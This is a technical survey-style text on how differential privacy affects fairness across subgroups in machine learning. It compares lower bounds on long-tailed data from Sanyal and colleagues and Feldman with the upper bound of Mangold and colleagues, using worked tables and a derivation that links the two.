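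Lemma 1, unlike the theorems, can isolate the effect of privacy. A non-private learner needs only one record from a subpopulation to learn its label and make no mistakes on it, so any error that the lemma implies for a subpopulation with at least one record is due to privacy. The next table applies the sharper form of the lemma to the example, dividing the same 20% of the population among fewer and fewer rare subpopulations. It assumes negligible error on the large subpopulations.

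| Rare subpopulations | Expected records, each | Never appear | Gap without privacy | Least gap at ε = 1 | Least gap at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 14.7 | 24.6 | 38.0 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 30.3 |

At ε = 0.1, privacy adds at least 7 points in the first row, 23 in the second and 30 in the third. Its effect is largest in the last row, where each rare subpopulation has about five records. A non-private learner does almost perfectly there, while a private one is close to guessing. Theorem 2 excludes this case because p/c is 5. At ε = 1, most of the harm in the last row disappears. These figures are lower bounds, so a real training method can do worse. Bounding the added gap from above requires a different argument, such as the upper bound of Mangold and colleagues.

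A lender worried about accuracy for rare kinds of applicant could start by counting its records of each kind. If it has no records of a kind, it needs more data or better features, whatever the value of ε. Privacy is the more likely cause of poor accuracy for kinds with only a few records when ε is small.

### Feldman's argument about memorizing rare examples

Sanyal and colleagues based their population on a model from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which tried to explain why neural networks fit even odd and mislabelled training examples. Feldman compares every learner with the best possible non-private one, so failing on subpopulations that no learner could have learned does not count against a private learner.

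Suppose a sample of n records contains only one from a particular subpopulation. That subpopulation may be so rare that another member will hardly ever appear, and then fitting the record is pointless. Or it may have a frequency of about 1/n, and then fitting the record helps with future cases. The learner cannot tell which is true from one record, so to gain accuracy from the useful records, it must also memorize the labels of the useless ones.

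Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on the extra error from failing to do so. Let τ₁ be the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. The learner's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of these single records that it gets wrong. The bound is substantial only when subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n make up a sizeable part of the population, as they do in a long-tailed distribution.

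Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 records, about 17% are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these records has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

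DP limits memorization directly. Feldman shows that if the other records don't help to predict a record's label, a private learner gets that label right with probability at most e^ε · ‖F‖∞ + δ. For ten equally likely classes at ε = 1, the bound is about 27%. Feldman also notes that group privacy extends the result to subpopulations with several records, which anticipates Lemma 1.

Feldman's work includes a calculation that covers both DP and fairness, although Sanyal and colleagues write that the work focuses on neither. The table shows three groups, each with ten classes and Zipf frequencies, at ε = log 6, or about 1.8.

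| Records in the group | Subpopulations in the group | Lowest possible error | Least that privacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The minimum error added by privacy more than doubles when a group's data is cut to a fifth, or when the group is split into five times as many subpopulations. But most of the difference between the groups would again exist without privacy. The lowest possible errors in the first two rows differ by 9.5 points, while the minimum errors added by privacy differ by 2 points.

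Feldman suggests that a weaker privacy parameter for the group that loses more accuracy could even out the losses. This would make people in that group easier to identify, which Feldman accepts only if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

Sanyal and colleagues tested their predictions on four kinds of data. They trained neural networks with DP-SGD on the synthetic data and used a private random forest on the Law School dataset.

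| Data | Task | Who counts as the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Two labels, assigned to clusters at random | Members of many small clusters |
| CelebA | Predict a face's gender label | Combinations of 11 attributes that appear fewer than 40 times in the test set |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort images into ten classes | Test images that depend heavily on one atypical training image |
| Law School | Two-class prediction from 12 features | A group defined by two of the features |

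On the synthetic data, increasing the number of small clusters relative to the sample widened the gap, especially at small ε. Accuracy on the minority fell while overall accuracy hardly changed. As ε increased, the gap went through the same two phases as with the label-flipping learner. It was small at the strictest settings, where overall accuracy was about 60%, then grew until overall accuracy reached roughly 80%, and shrank after that.

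CIFAR-10 and Law School also showed both phases. On CelebA the gap only shrank as ε rose, because the models were fairly accurate at every ε that Sanyal and colleagues tried. They also repeated the CelebA test with cut-offs from 5 to 100 photographs instead of 40. The pattern was the same, but the worst gap was smaller when the minority included larger subpopulations.

The two-phase curve is good evidence that strict privacy can shrink a gap by lowering accuracy for the majority, and that looser privacy can widen the gap again before it improves accuracy for the minority. It is much weaker evidence for the lower bounds, because Lemma 1 covers only combinations that appear at most six times in the training data when ε = 0.1. A combination that appears just under 40 times among CelebA's 20,000 test photographs should appear about 320 times among the 160,000 training photographs.

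Real subpopulations also share features, so a network that was never trained on a particular combination of hat, glasses and wavy hair can still label it from similar faces. The theorems assume this is impossible. If the rest of the data predicts a rare subpopulation's label with 95% confidence, the argument of Lemma 1 gives a lower bound of only 0.05/3, or about 1.7%, on the error rate.

The CIFAR-10 test has a different weakness. Sanyal and colleagues picked the minority using influence scores, which estimate how much a model's accuracy on one image depends on having trained on another. The minority therefore consists of images that a non-private model gets right largely because it memorized particular training images. DP limits memorization, so some loss of accuracy on the minority was to be expected. The test supports Feldman's mechanism, but it cannot show how often a model's accuracy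 on people in a protected group depends on memorization.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on image classification and on language have both supported Feldman's theory. The survey also says it is unclear how far theoretical settings of this kind generalize to more typical datasets.

### Subgroups of the same size that fare differently

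Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA a second time, using 11 different attributes. Subpopulation sizes were distributed very similarly in both divisions, but private training widened the gap for small subpopulations only in the first. This difference may be the most informative result, and the theory does not predict it.

The first set of attributes included lipstick, heavy makeup, earrings and hats, while the second included double chins, pale skin, rosy cheeks, neckties and necklaces. Since the task was to predict gender, part of the explanation may be that the first set produced more rare faces that contradict the usual pattern, such as men wearing lipstick. It can't be the whole explanation, because neckties and necklaces also go with gender. Sanyal and colleagues leave the question open. A lender or hospital cannot predict from size alone which of its small subgroups will suffer.

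Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive upper and lower bounds on each group's loss after DP-SGD in a small neural network. The part of the loss due to privacy depends on the group's share of the data and on how strong its distinguishing features are relative to the noise. A small group with distinctive features can therefore do better than a larger group with faint features. They also point out that Sanyal and colleagues' theorems describe an infinitely large sample, although Lemma 1 holds for any dataset.

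The number of examples needed to ease the conflict also varies with the problem. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) measures how much irrelevant information about its training data an accurate learner must retain. When the task is to recognize members of a bell-shaped cluster, the minimum is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ten examples cut it to about a tenth. In a problem with yes-or-no features, each additional example cuts the minimum to about a quarter of its previous value. The paper also extends the result to mixtures of clusters, where clusters with fewer examples contribute more to the minimum.

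When groups are known in advance, a learner can directly minimize the risk of the worst-off one. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (Zhou and Bassily, 2024) gives a private algorithm for this and bounds its excess risk. If the total amount of data is fixed, doubling the number of groups doubles the part of the bound due to privacy but raises the part due to sampling by only 41%. The rate is nearly optimal when each group has a fixed dataset of equal size, so dividing a population more finely increases the excess risk due to privacy, even for a learner designed to protect the worst-off group.

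At the looser values of ε common in practice, the lower bounds explain very little. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Without privacy, the networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, but with DP-SGD they were markedly less accurate on the atypical ones. They attribute this gap to clipping and noise, which suppress memorization, but their theory compares only upper bounds on the two error rates and so does not prove that one is higher.

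The argument behind Lemma 1 gives almost no reason to expect such a gap. With ten equally likely classes, the sharper bound at ε = 8 allows an error rate as low as 0.3% on a subpopulation that appears once. A gap at this ε is therefore more likely to come from how DP-SGD trains a network than from the privacy guarantee, and a better private method might reduce it.

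## The upper bound on how much privacy can change fairness

If privacy noise barely moves a model's parameters, the private model makes almost the same predictions as the non-private one, so the added gap has to be small. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) uses this reasoning to derive an upper bound on the added gap. Unlike the lower bounds for long-tailed data, the upper bound assumes no particular kind of population, but it requires a convex training problem with a penalty on large parameters, as in regularized logistic regression.

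### Why close models have similar group accuracies

A model's margin on a person, written ρ, is its score for the correct label minus its best score for any other label. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Mangold and colleagues assume that moving the parameters by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d, where L can differ from person to person. In a linear model with two labels, the score is w·x, where w is the parameter vector and x is the person's feature vector. L is then the length of x.

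Take two models h and h′ whose parameters are a distance d apart. For one of them to be right about a person and the other wrong, the margin has to change sign, which is possible only if |ρ| ≤ L·d. So each person has a safe distance, |ρ|/L, and nothing changes for that person while the parameters move less than this. The accuracies of the two models on group k can differ by at most the share of the group whose safe distance is too short:

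|acc_k(h) − acc_k(h′)| ≤ Pr(|ρ|/L ≤ d | group k).

The last step is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has average A, the probability that it reaches a is at most A/a. The ratio L/|ρ| reaches 1/d exactly when the safe distance is at most d, so

Pr(|ρ|/L ≤ d | group k) ≤ d · E[L/|ρ| | group k].

The bound is small if the two models are close together and few people in the group are near the decision boundary. The margins can be computed from either model. "Group k" can also be any subset of people, such as the women who would repay a loan.

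### From accuracy to fairness measures

The gap in this section is a group's accuracy minus everyone's accuracy. Each term can change by at most its own bound, so the gap can change by at most

d · (E[L/|ρ| | group k] + E[L/|ρ|]).

Equal opportunity restricts both averages to people whose correct label is the desirable one, and equalized odds does the same for each label separately. The argument also covers demographic parity when there are only two labels, because a group's approval rate can then change only if some prediction switches between right and wrong. These measures all concern the model's decisions, whereas Tran and colleagues had earlier analysed gaps between groups in its loss.

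Mangold and colleagues average the absolute gaps over the groups to summarize a model in one number. With two groups, this average is always half the direct difference between them. If a model is right about 90% of one group and 80% of the other, the average is 5 points, whatever their sizes.

### How far the noise moves a model

Under output perturbation the distance d is simply the length of the noise vector. With n training records, the sensitivity is at most 2G/(nμ), as in the analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues, where G is the largest slope of the loss and μ is the weight of the penalty. Gaussian noise for this sensitivity has standard deviation σ = 2G·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(nμε) in each coordinate. With p parameters (p no longer stands for the share of rare subpopulations), the noise vector has length at most

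d = 2σ·√(p · ln(2/ζ)) = (4G/(nμε)) · √(2p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ))

with probability at least 1 − ζ. Multiplying d by the averages of L/|ρ| gives the theorem. If everything except p and n stays fixed, the bound on the added gap shrinks at a rate of √p/n, up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose a lender trains a model with 20 parameters and μ = 1, where every input has length 1 and G = 1. The lender wants a bound that holds with 99% probability at ε = 1 and δ = 1/n². Then d is 0.0028 with 100,000 customers and 0.025 with 10,000.

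| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 0.2 or −0.2 | 90% | 60% |
| Margin of 0.02 or −0.02 | 10% | 40% |
| Average of 1/(size of margin) | 9.5 | 23 |
| 100,000 customers: largest accuracy change by Markov | 2.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 100,000 customers: share with too short a safe distance | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 customers: largest accuracy change by Markov | 23.9 points | 57.8 points |
| 10,000 customers: share with too short a safe distance | 10% | 40% |

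Group B has the weaker guarantee because more of its members are close to the boundary. Markov's inequality also makes the bound loose. With 100,000 customers, no prediction can change, yet the bound still allows a 6.5-point change for group B.

Mangold and colleagues prove the same √p/n rate for DP-SGD, but that result is weaker in several ways. The bound grows with 1/√ζ instead of √ln(2/ζ), which at 99% probability means a factor of 10 instead of 2.3. Their version of DP-SGD doesn't clip gradients, because it assumes that the loss already has a bounded slope. (The proof in the appendix drops a factor of p, but restoring it gives the rate in the theorem.)

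A more serious problem is the assumption that individual gradients at the best non-private model vary no more than the privacy noise. As n grows, the noise shrinks roughly as 1/n, but the variation between people's gradients usually doesn't shrink. The assumption therefore fails with enough data, and large datasets are where the bound should be useful. Mangold and colleagues note that variance reduction, a way of making gradient estimates less erratic, removes the need for the assumption. Without it, the theorem is well supported only for output perturbation, the only method they used in their experiments.

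### The bound on two large datasets

The experiments used regularized logistic regression on CelebA and on folktables, a dataset derived from the US Census. The groups were men and women, and the models did not use sex as a feature. At ε = 1 and δ = 1/n², the added gap has the following limits with 99% probability, in percentage points:

| | CelebA | folktables |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 182,339 | 1,498,050 |
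| Equal opportunity | 10.44 | 0.17 |
| Equalized odds | 9.75 | 0.26 |
| Demographic parity | 9.75 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy gap | 9.75 | 0.26 |
| Overall accuracy | 4.87 | 0.13 |

The first four rows are averages over the two groups, and each adds the limit for a group to the limit for everyone. In the CelebA accuracy row, the limit for a group's own accuracy averages about 4.9 points, so the difference in accuracy between men and women can change by up to twice that, or about 9.8 points.

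The limit on the accuracy gap is 37 times lower for folktables than for CelebA. Folktables has eight times as many records and about a quarter as many features, which by the √p/n rate should make the limit roughly 15 times lower. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the margins and the scale of the features.

A limit of 10 points offers little reassurance, because the added gaps people worry about are often smaller. Mangold and colleagues consider the bounds meaningful from about 100,000 training records at ε = 1 on both datasets. With all the records, they consider them meaningful from about ε = 1 for CelebA and ε = 0.1 for folktables. Most datasets in the fairness literature are much smaller, such as Adult, which has about 45,000 records.

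They also drew 100 private models for each setting and recorded the smallest and largest gaps. These gaps approached the non-private model's gap as n or ε increased, following the same trend as the bound but staying well inside it. Using the actual distance between the private and non-private models tightened the bound. When they also used the direction of the noise, the bound came within a small constant factor of the gap of the most distant private model. Nobody outside the training process can tighten the bound this way, since it requires both models.

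The bound is loose in large part because it treats the noise as if it pointed in the worst direction for everyone. With 40 parameters, d is 29σ at 99% probability. But the noise changes the score of a person with an input of length 1 by only about σ, because most of the noise vector points in directions unrelated to that person's features. If people's safe distances are evenly spread near zero, the share of predictions that flip is on average about 70 times smaller than the share of people within d. Some of the flips also turn errors into correct predictions.

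The factor √p therefore appears to be an artifact of the proof. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the chance that a person's prediction flips depends only on σ and on the score divided by the length of x. A follow-up paper, *On the Impact of Output Perturbation on Fairness in Binary Linear Classification*, proves bounds in terms of this ratio, called the angular margin. The distribution of the angular margin determines the effect on group fairness, while the bound for individual fairness grows with the dimension of the model.

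### When people are close to the decision boundary

The theorem requires the average of L/|ρ| to be finite, and for many ordinary models it isn't. Suppose safe distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The half of people whose safe distance is between ½ and 1 contribute 0.69 to the average of 1/(safe distance). The quarter between ¼ and ½ contribute another 0.69, as do the eighth between ⅛ and ¼, and so on forever. The average is therefore infinite, and so is the bound. The same happens whenever the density of safe distances is positive at zero, as one would expect with continuous features such as income.

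A finite test set hides the problem because the average over it is finite unless someone's margin is exactly zero. But the average keeps increasing as the test set grows, and it depends heavily on whoever is closest to the boundary.

Fortunately the problem lies in Markov's inequality and not in the argument before it. In this example the share of people with a safe distance of at most d is simply d. Mangold and colleagues also give a version with a Chernoff bound, which replaces 1/(safe distance) with an exponential. Writing r for the safe distance, for any t > 0,

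Pr(r ≤ d) ≤ e^(td) · E[e^(−tr)].

If the density of r never exceeds f, the average on the right is at most f/t. Choosing t = 1/d then gives a bound of e·f·d, or about 2.72·f·d. This bound is finite and still proportional to d, so it still has the √p/n rate.

The experiments combine the Chernoff bound with another refinement, which excludes everyone whose safe distance is longer than d. With both, the best choice of t is as close to zero as possible, and the bound becomes exactly the share of people whose safe distance is at most d. Anyone using the theorem can therefore skip both inequalities and count those people.

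### How much the strong penalty matters

Mangold and colleagues use a very strong penalty, μ = 1, in their experiments. If every input has length at most 1, a logistic regression trained with this penalty has a parameter vector of length at most 0.40, so all its predicted probabilities fall between 40% and 60%. With a penalty of 0.05, they can range from about 9% to 91%.

The bound on d is inversely proportional to μ, so it is 20 times larger at μ = 0.05 than at μ = 1, and infinite at μ = 0. Weaker regularization also lengthens the parameter vector, which increases the margins and partly offsets the larger bound. While the penalty dominates the objective, the vector grows almost as fast as the noise. As μ falls further, the data determine the vector's length, and it stops growing while the bound on the noise continues to rise.

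The √p/n rate also assumes that μ stays fixed as the dataset grows, but people often weaken the penalty when they have more data. If μ is proportional to 1/√n, the rate becomes √p/√n. The default in scikit-learn, the library used for the experiments, corresponds to μ = 1/n. The bound on d then hardly changes with n, so it doesn't guarantee that the added gap will shrink with more data.

Strong regularization can also make the non-private model less accurate, and the theorem does not include that loss of accuracy. A lender could meet the bound by choosing a model so crude that noise hardly affects it. A better comparison would be between the private model and the best non-private model the lender could have trained, which may use much weaker regularization.

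Mangold and colleagues suggest learning privately with large margins to get better fairness guarantees. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* gives an efficient algorithm that does this for linear classification. If a margin of γ separates the two labels after some outliers are removed, the algorithm's error rate on the training data is at most about 1/(γ²εn) plus the number of outliers divided by γn, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100,000 records, γ = 0.1, ε = 1 and 100 outliers, that comes to 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%. However, this limits only the overall error. All the errors could fall on a group that makes up 2% of the data, which would then have an error rate of 55%.

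### Small groups

The distance d depends on the total number of records, not the size of the group. Because everyone shares the same parameters, a group of 500 people in a dataset of a million has the same protection as a large group with similar margins. If a model had separate parameters for a small group, the model's p would be larger, and a weak penalty could leave those parameters very exposed to noise.

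A small group's gap is harder to measure. An auditor who uses a private model's gap on a sample to estimate the non-private model's gap in the whole population has to allow for sampling error as well as privacy noise. With two groups and a 1% chance of failure, Mangold and colleagues' formula adds 8.3 points for the accuracy of a group with 1,000 people in the sample, and 2.6 points for a group with 10,000. Even the second figure is ten times the folktables limit on the accuracy gap. The allowance is far larger if the sample is also the training data. For a linear model with 40 parameters, a group needs about 4 million members to bring it down to 10 points.

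The experiments compared only men and women, and both groups are large in CelebA and folktables. The results don't show how useful the bound would be for a small ethnic group or people with a rare disease.

### An unfair model stays unfair

The theorem limits how much privacy can change the gap, but not how large the gap is in the non-private model. Suppose a non-private folktables model has an equalized odds gap of 10 points. At ε = 1, its private version has a gap between 9.74 and 10.26 points with 99% probability, so privacy can do little to widen or narrow the gap.

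Mangold and colleagues suggest adding a convex fairness penalty to the training objective to make the non-private model fairer. The theorem would then imply that the private model is fairer too. They leave open how to choose the strength of the penalty privately and how to guarantee that the resulting model is accurate.

Privacy can widen an existing gap on smaller datasets. In *Towards Understanding the Fairness of Differentially Private Margin Classifiers*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues trained support vector machines and logistic regressions with three private methods, at ε from 1 to 8. They used penalties between 0 and 0.05 and measured the difference in true positive rates.

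| Dataset | Records | Groups | Non-private gap (linear support vector machine) | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 5,915 | Black and white | 11.7 points | Wider |
| Adult | 45,220 | Men and women | 7.2 points | Wider |
| Default | 30,000 | Men and women | 0.6 points | About the same |

On Default, removing members of the smaller group until it was outnumbered ten to one still hardly changed the gap. On Compas, the true positive rate fell more for black people, even though they outnumbered white people by about 1.5 to one. Both results fit the theory, in which the distance depends on the whole dataset and the harm depends on the margins.

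Ruan and colleagues also used a fairness method to reduce the non-private models' gaps before private training. On the Adult dataset, those gaps fell to between 2 and 3 points, and the private models' gaps were very similar. Ruan and colleagues conclude that a private classifier will be fair if its non-private version is.

That conclusion is too strong, because groups with the same true positive rate can have very different margins. Suppose a model correctly approves 90% of repayers in both groups, with margins of ±0.2 in group A and ±0.02 in group B. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score leaves group A's rate at 90%. In group B, the noise flips 16% of predictions and lowers the true positive rate to 77%, creating a 13-point gap between the groups. Before relying on a fair non-private model, a lender should compare the margins in each group as well as the error rates.

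### Neural networks

The first half of the proof doesn't need convexity. It applies to any two models whose margins change smoothly with their parameters, including many neural networks. But there is no useful bound on the distance between the private network and a non-private one. Even without privacy noise, two training runs of the same network can end with parameters that are far apart, and a large distance makes the fairness bound useless even if the networks make nearly the same predictions. Mangold and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

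Xu and Chen avoid the problem by tracking how a two-layer network's scores change during DP-SGD training. Their upper bound on each group's loss has three parts. The first shrinks as training continues, and the second falls with the square root of the number of records. The third comes from the privacy noise. At a fixed ε, it grows with the square root of the number of training steps, because training for more steps requires adding more noise at each step.

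These bounds apply to the private model's loss in each group, so the difference between two groups' bounds doesn't bound how much privacy widens the gap between them. One of the paper's experiments has the same limitation. Networks trained on MNIST at ε = 3 recognized 97% of 5s when the training data included 3,000 examples of that digit, and 71% when it included 100. The paper doesn't report non-private accuracy for the same data, so some of that drop could have happened without privacy.

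*Differentially Private Non-convex Learning* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the first bound on the excess risk of DP-SGD for deeper networks, which holds when both the dataset and the network are large enough. The bound covers only the average over the whole population, so a private network could be 1 percentage point less accurate overall and still 20 points less accurate for a group that makes up 5% of the population.

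## Both bounds applied to one problem

Sanyal and colleagues prove that an accurate private learner can be forced to have a large gap. Mangold and colleagues prove that privacy's effect on the gap vanishes as the amount of data grows. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites the two results together in its review of earlier work. Both hold in the simple model below, though they seem contradictory. The derivation is original to this reference.

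### One parameter per subpopulation

This example uses the long-tailed population from the lower bound, with two labels, +1 and −1, and a model that has a separate parameter w for each subpopulation. The model predicts +1 for a subpopulation if its w is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training consists of logistic regression on m records with a regularization penalty of weight μ, followed by output perturbation.

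Consider a subpopulation with r records, all labelled +1. At the minimum of the training objective, the pull of the data equals the pull of the penalty:

μw = (r/m) · 1/(1 + e^w).

While w is small, the last fraction is about ½, so the score is about r/(2mμ). As in the upper bound, one record can move the parameters by at most 2/(mμ), and the noise on each parameter has standard deviation

σ = √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / (mμε).

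Dividing the score by σ cancels both m and μ. For δ = 0.00001, the score is rε/19.4 standard deviations from zero, and the chance that noise flips the prediction is

Φ(−rε/19.4).

So for a fixed δ, only rε matters. Collecting more records from other subpopulations shrinks the noise and this subpopulation's score by the same factor.

| Records of the subpopulation | Flipped at ε = 1 | Flipped at ε = 0.1 |
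|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.8% | 49.0% |
| 20 | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39.8% |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 |

The running example has 100,000 records, 8 large subpopulations and 100,000 rare ones. A large subpopulation has about 10,000 records. With μ = 1 and ε = 1, its score is about 500 standard deviations from zero.

The cancellation occurs only when the penalty is strong. With μ = 1/m, the default in scikit-learn, scores are no longer small, and they grow only logarithmically with r. At ε = 1, the noise then flips 39% of predictions for a subpopulation with 50 records and 23% for one with 10,000.

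### Comparison with the lower bound's threshold

By Lemma 1 of the lower bound, every private learner errs at least one sixth of the time on a subpopulation with up to (log 2)/ε, or 0.69/ε, records. Output perturbation errs that often on subpopulations with up to about 19/ε records, a threshold 27 times higher. At ε = 1, Lemma 1 applies only to subpopulations that are missing from the data, while output perturbation errs at least one sixth of the time on subpopulations with as many as 18 records.

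Part of the difference is avoidable. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the exact calibration from Balle and Wang's *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) removes about 41% of the noise variance. The general bound on sensitivity is also too cautious here. Changing one record's label moves its subpopulation's parameter by at most 1/(mμ), and at μ = 1 moving a record between subpopulations has a smaller effect, so half the noise is enough. With both corrections, the chance of a flip at r = 5 and ε = 1 falls from 40% to 25%, and at r = 50 it is negligible. (Exactly calibrated noise is not quite proportional to 1/ε, so rε then decides the matter only approximately.)

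For very rare subpopulations, the label-flipping learner from the lower bound is more accurate than even the corrected version, erring only 12% of the time at r = 5 and ε = 1. For large subpopulations, output perturbation is more accurate. At r = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, it errs less than one time in a million, while label flipping errs 31% of the time. The constant in front of 1/ε therefore depends on the training method, and a subpopulation can lose accuracy at counts well above those that Lemma 1 covers.

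This may help explain why Sanyal and colleagues found gaps on CelebA for combinations of attributes too common for Lemma 1 to cover. At ε = 0.1, the threshold for output perturbation is about 190 records. But they trained their networks with DP-SGD, not output perturbation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What the upper bound says about the same model

The upper bound compares each person's safe distance with the length d of the whole noise vector. In this model the safe distance is just the size of the score, r/(2mμ). With p parameters, 99% probability and δ = 0.00001, the theorem takes d to be 44.6 · √p/(mμε). Its limit on the change in a subpopulation's accuracy is d divided by the safe distance:

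89 · √p/(rε).

Again, m and μ cancel. The margins shrink as fast as the noise, so a smaller d does not help a rare subpopulation unless r increases.

The example has 100,008 parameters. For a subpopulation with one record at ε = 1, the theorem limits the change in accuracy to 2.8 million percentage points. For a subpopulation with no records, the score is zero and the limit is infinite. Counting the people within distance d, instead of using Markov's inequality, gives a limit of 100% in both cases.

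The theorem is equally uninformative about the large subpopulations. For one with 10,000 records, the limit is over 280 percentage points, although the true chance of a flip is below 10^(−50,000). The noise vector is long because it has 100,008 coordinates, but only one of them affects any given subpopulation.

The theorem also overestimates the length of the vector. With this many coordinates, the length is almost certain to be within a few percent of σ√p, and the theorem's d is 4.6 times as large. If σ√p replaces d, the bound does show that noise will practically never flip the large subpopulations' predictions at ε = 1. It fails to show this at ε = 0.5, although it is still true there.

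The results for output perturbation with δ = 0.00001 fit into four ranges:

| rε for a subpopulation | Effect of privacy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any private learner errs at least 27% of the time |
| 1 to 50 | The harm depends on the method; output perturbation flips between 48% and 0.5% of predictions |
| 50 to 89√p | Output perturbation flips almost nothing, but the upper bound cannot show it |
| Above 89√p | The upper bound guarantees, with 99% probability, that no prediction changes |

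The outcome thus depends on how often each subpopulation appears, relative to 1/ε. Privacy raises the critical frequency in Feldman's memorization argument from around 1/m to some multiple of 1/(mε).

Mangold and colleagues obtained informative limits on datasets with many records and few parameters. CelebA has about 5,000 training records per feature and folktables has about 170,000. The long-tailed example has one record per parameter.

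### Two meanings of "more data"

Mangold and colleagues hold the number of parameters fixed as the data grow, so the number of records in every subpopulation rises in proportion. Sanyal and colleagues let the number of rare subpopulations grow with the data, so the number of records in each rare subpopulation never rises. The next table follows Mangold and colleagues' assumption, adding records while keeping the example's 100,000 rare subpopulations, with μ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

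| Records in total | Expected records per rare subpopulation | Error on rare, non-private | Error on rare, private | Predictions the upper bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 40.9% | 49.6% | None |
| 1 million | 2 | 6.8% | 45.9% | Large subpopulations |
| 10 million | 20 | 0.0% | 15.7% | Large subpopulations |
| 100 million | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Large subpopulations |
| 20 billion | 40,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | All |

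The error that privacy adds on the rare subpopulations first grows with more data, from 9 percentage points at 100,000 records to 39 at a million, because by then the non-private model has learned most of these subpopulations and the private one hasn't. The added error then disappears somewhere between 10 million and 100 million records, though the upper bound guarantees this only from about 14 billion.

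(A δ of 0.00001 is too large for the bigger datasets. With δ = 1/m², as Mangold and colleagues choose, the constant 19.4 would be about 27 at 100,000 records and 34 at 100 million.)

Under Sanyal and colleagues' assumption, the error rates in the first row stay the same as the dataset grows. The upper bound's d shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the bound covers the large subpopulations once there are about 840,000 records, but it never covers the rare ones.

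Which assumption is more realistic depends on where the new records come from. A lender that signs up more customers like its existing ones moves down the table, but one that expands into new regions and products may keep adding kinds of applicant it has seen only once or twice.

### When subpopulations share features

Real models don't have a separate parameter for every kind of person. The derivation extends to shared features if the penalty is strong and every input has length 1. The trained parameter vector is then approximately the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label and divided by 2mμ. For a person with features x and label y, the count r becomes a weighted count:

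r(x) = Σ y · yᵢ · (xᵢ · x),

where the sum runs over the training records. A record with the same features and label counts as 1, an unrelated record as 0, and a similar record with the opposite label counts against. The chance that noise puts this person's score on the wrong side of zero is again about Φ(−r(x)ε/19.4).

Suppose 10,000 applicants each belong to a different subpopulation but share a feature that gives any two of them a similarity of ½. If they all repaid, each has a weighted count of about 5,000, and privacy at ε = 1 is harmless even though every subpopulation has only one record. If one of them defaulted, that applicant's weighted count is about −5,000, so the model misclassifies that applicant with or without privacy. Privacy would matter in a more flexible model that could memorize the exception.

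The networks that Xu and Chen study have a similar quantity. In their upper bound, the privacy part of a group's loss is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, times the ratio of feature size to noise, times a clipping factor. Suppose each batch is a fixed fraction of the data and the number of steps is fixed. The noise is then roughly proportional to C/(mε), where C is the clipping threshold. Substituting this into their formula cancels C and leaves a bound inversely proportional to

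rε · (feature length)/(feature length + background length),

where r is the group's count and "background" means the part of the input that carries no information about the label. In their synthetic data, feature lengths range from 4 to 0.5 and the background has a length of about 2. A group with the weakest features would need 3.3 times as many records as one with the strongest to get the same bound.

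Xu and Chen also tested the role of feature size on real images by adding a border to each image and shrinking the result to the original size. The number of training images stayed the same. At ε = 3, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97% with no border to 86% with the widest, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58% to 46%. They don't report non-private accuracy on the padded images, so some of the loss may come from smaller objects being harder to recognize.

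In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a single atypical image affects the network at each step in proportion to 1/m. The privacy noise shrinks at about the same rate if the batch grows with the dataset, so a larger dataset does not make the image easier to memorize.

### What to measure in a real dataset

To find out which bound is relevant, someone with access to the training data would need to measure the following:

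1. **The count of each kind of case, multiplied by ε.** This is the easiest check, but it depends on how one divides the data. The two divisions of CelebA that Sanyal and colleagues compared had similar counts and very different gaps.
2. **How much other records help.** For a strongly regularized linear model, the weighted count measures this directly. For other models, one can retrain without a subpopulation's records and see whether accuracy on it falls. If it hardly changes, the subpopulation's own count matters little.
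3. **Each person's score relative to the noise on that score.** Under output perturbation of a linear model, the noise on a score has standard deviation σ times the length of the person's input. Comparing the two gives the chance of a flip for each person, and averaging over a group gives the expected share of flipped predictions, with no need for either bound.
4. **Feature strength and gradient length in each group, for DP-SGD.** Two groups with equal counts can differ in both.
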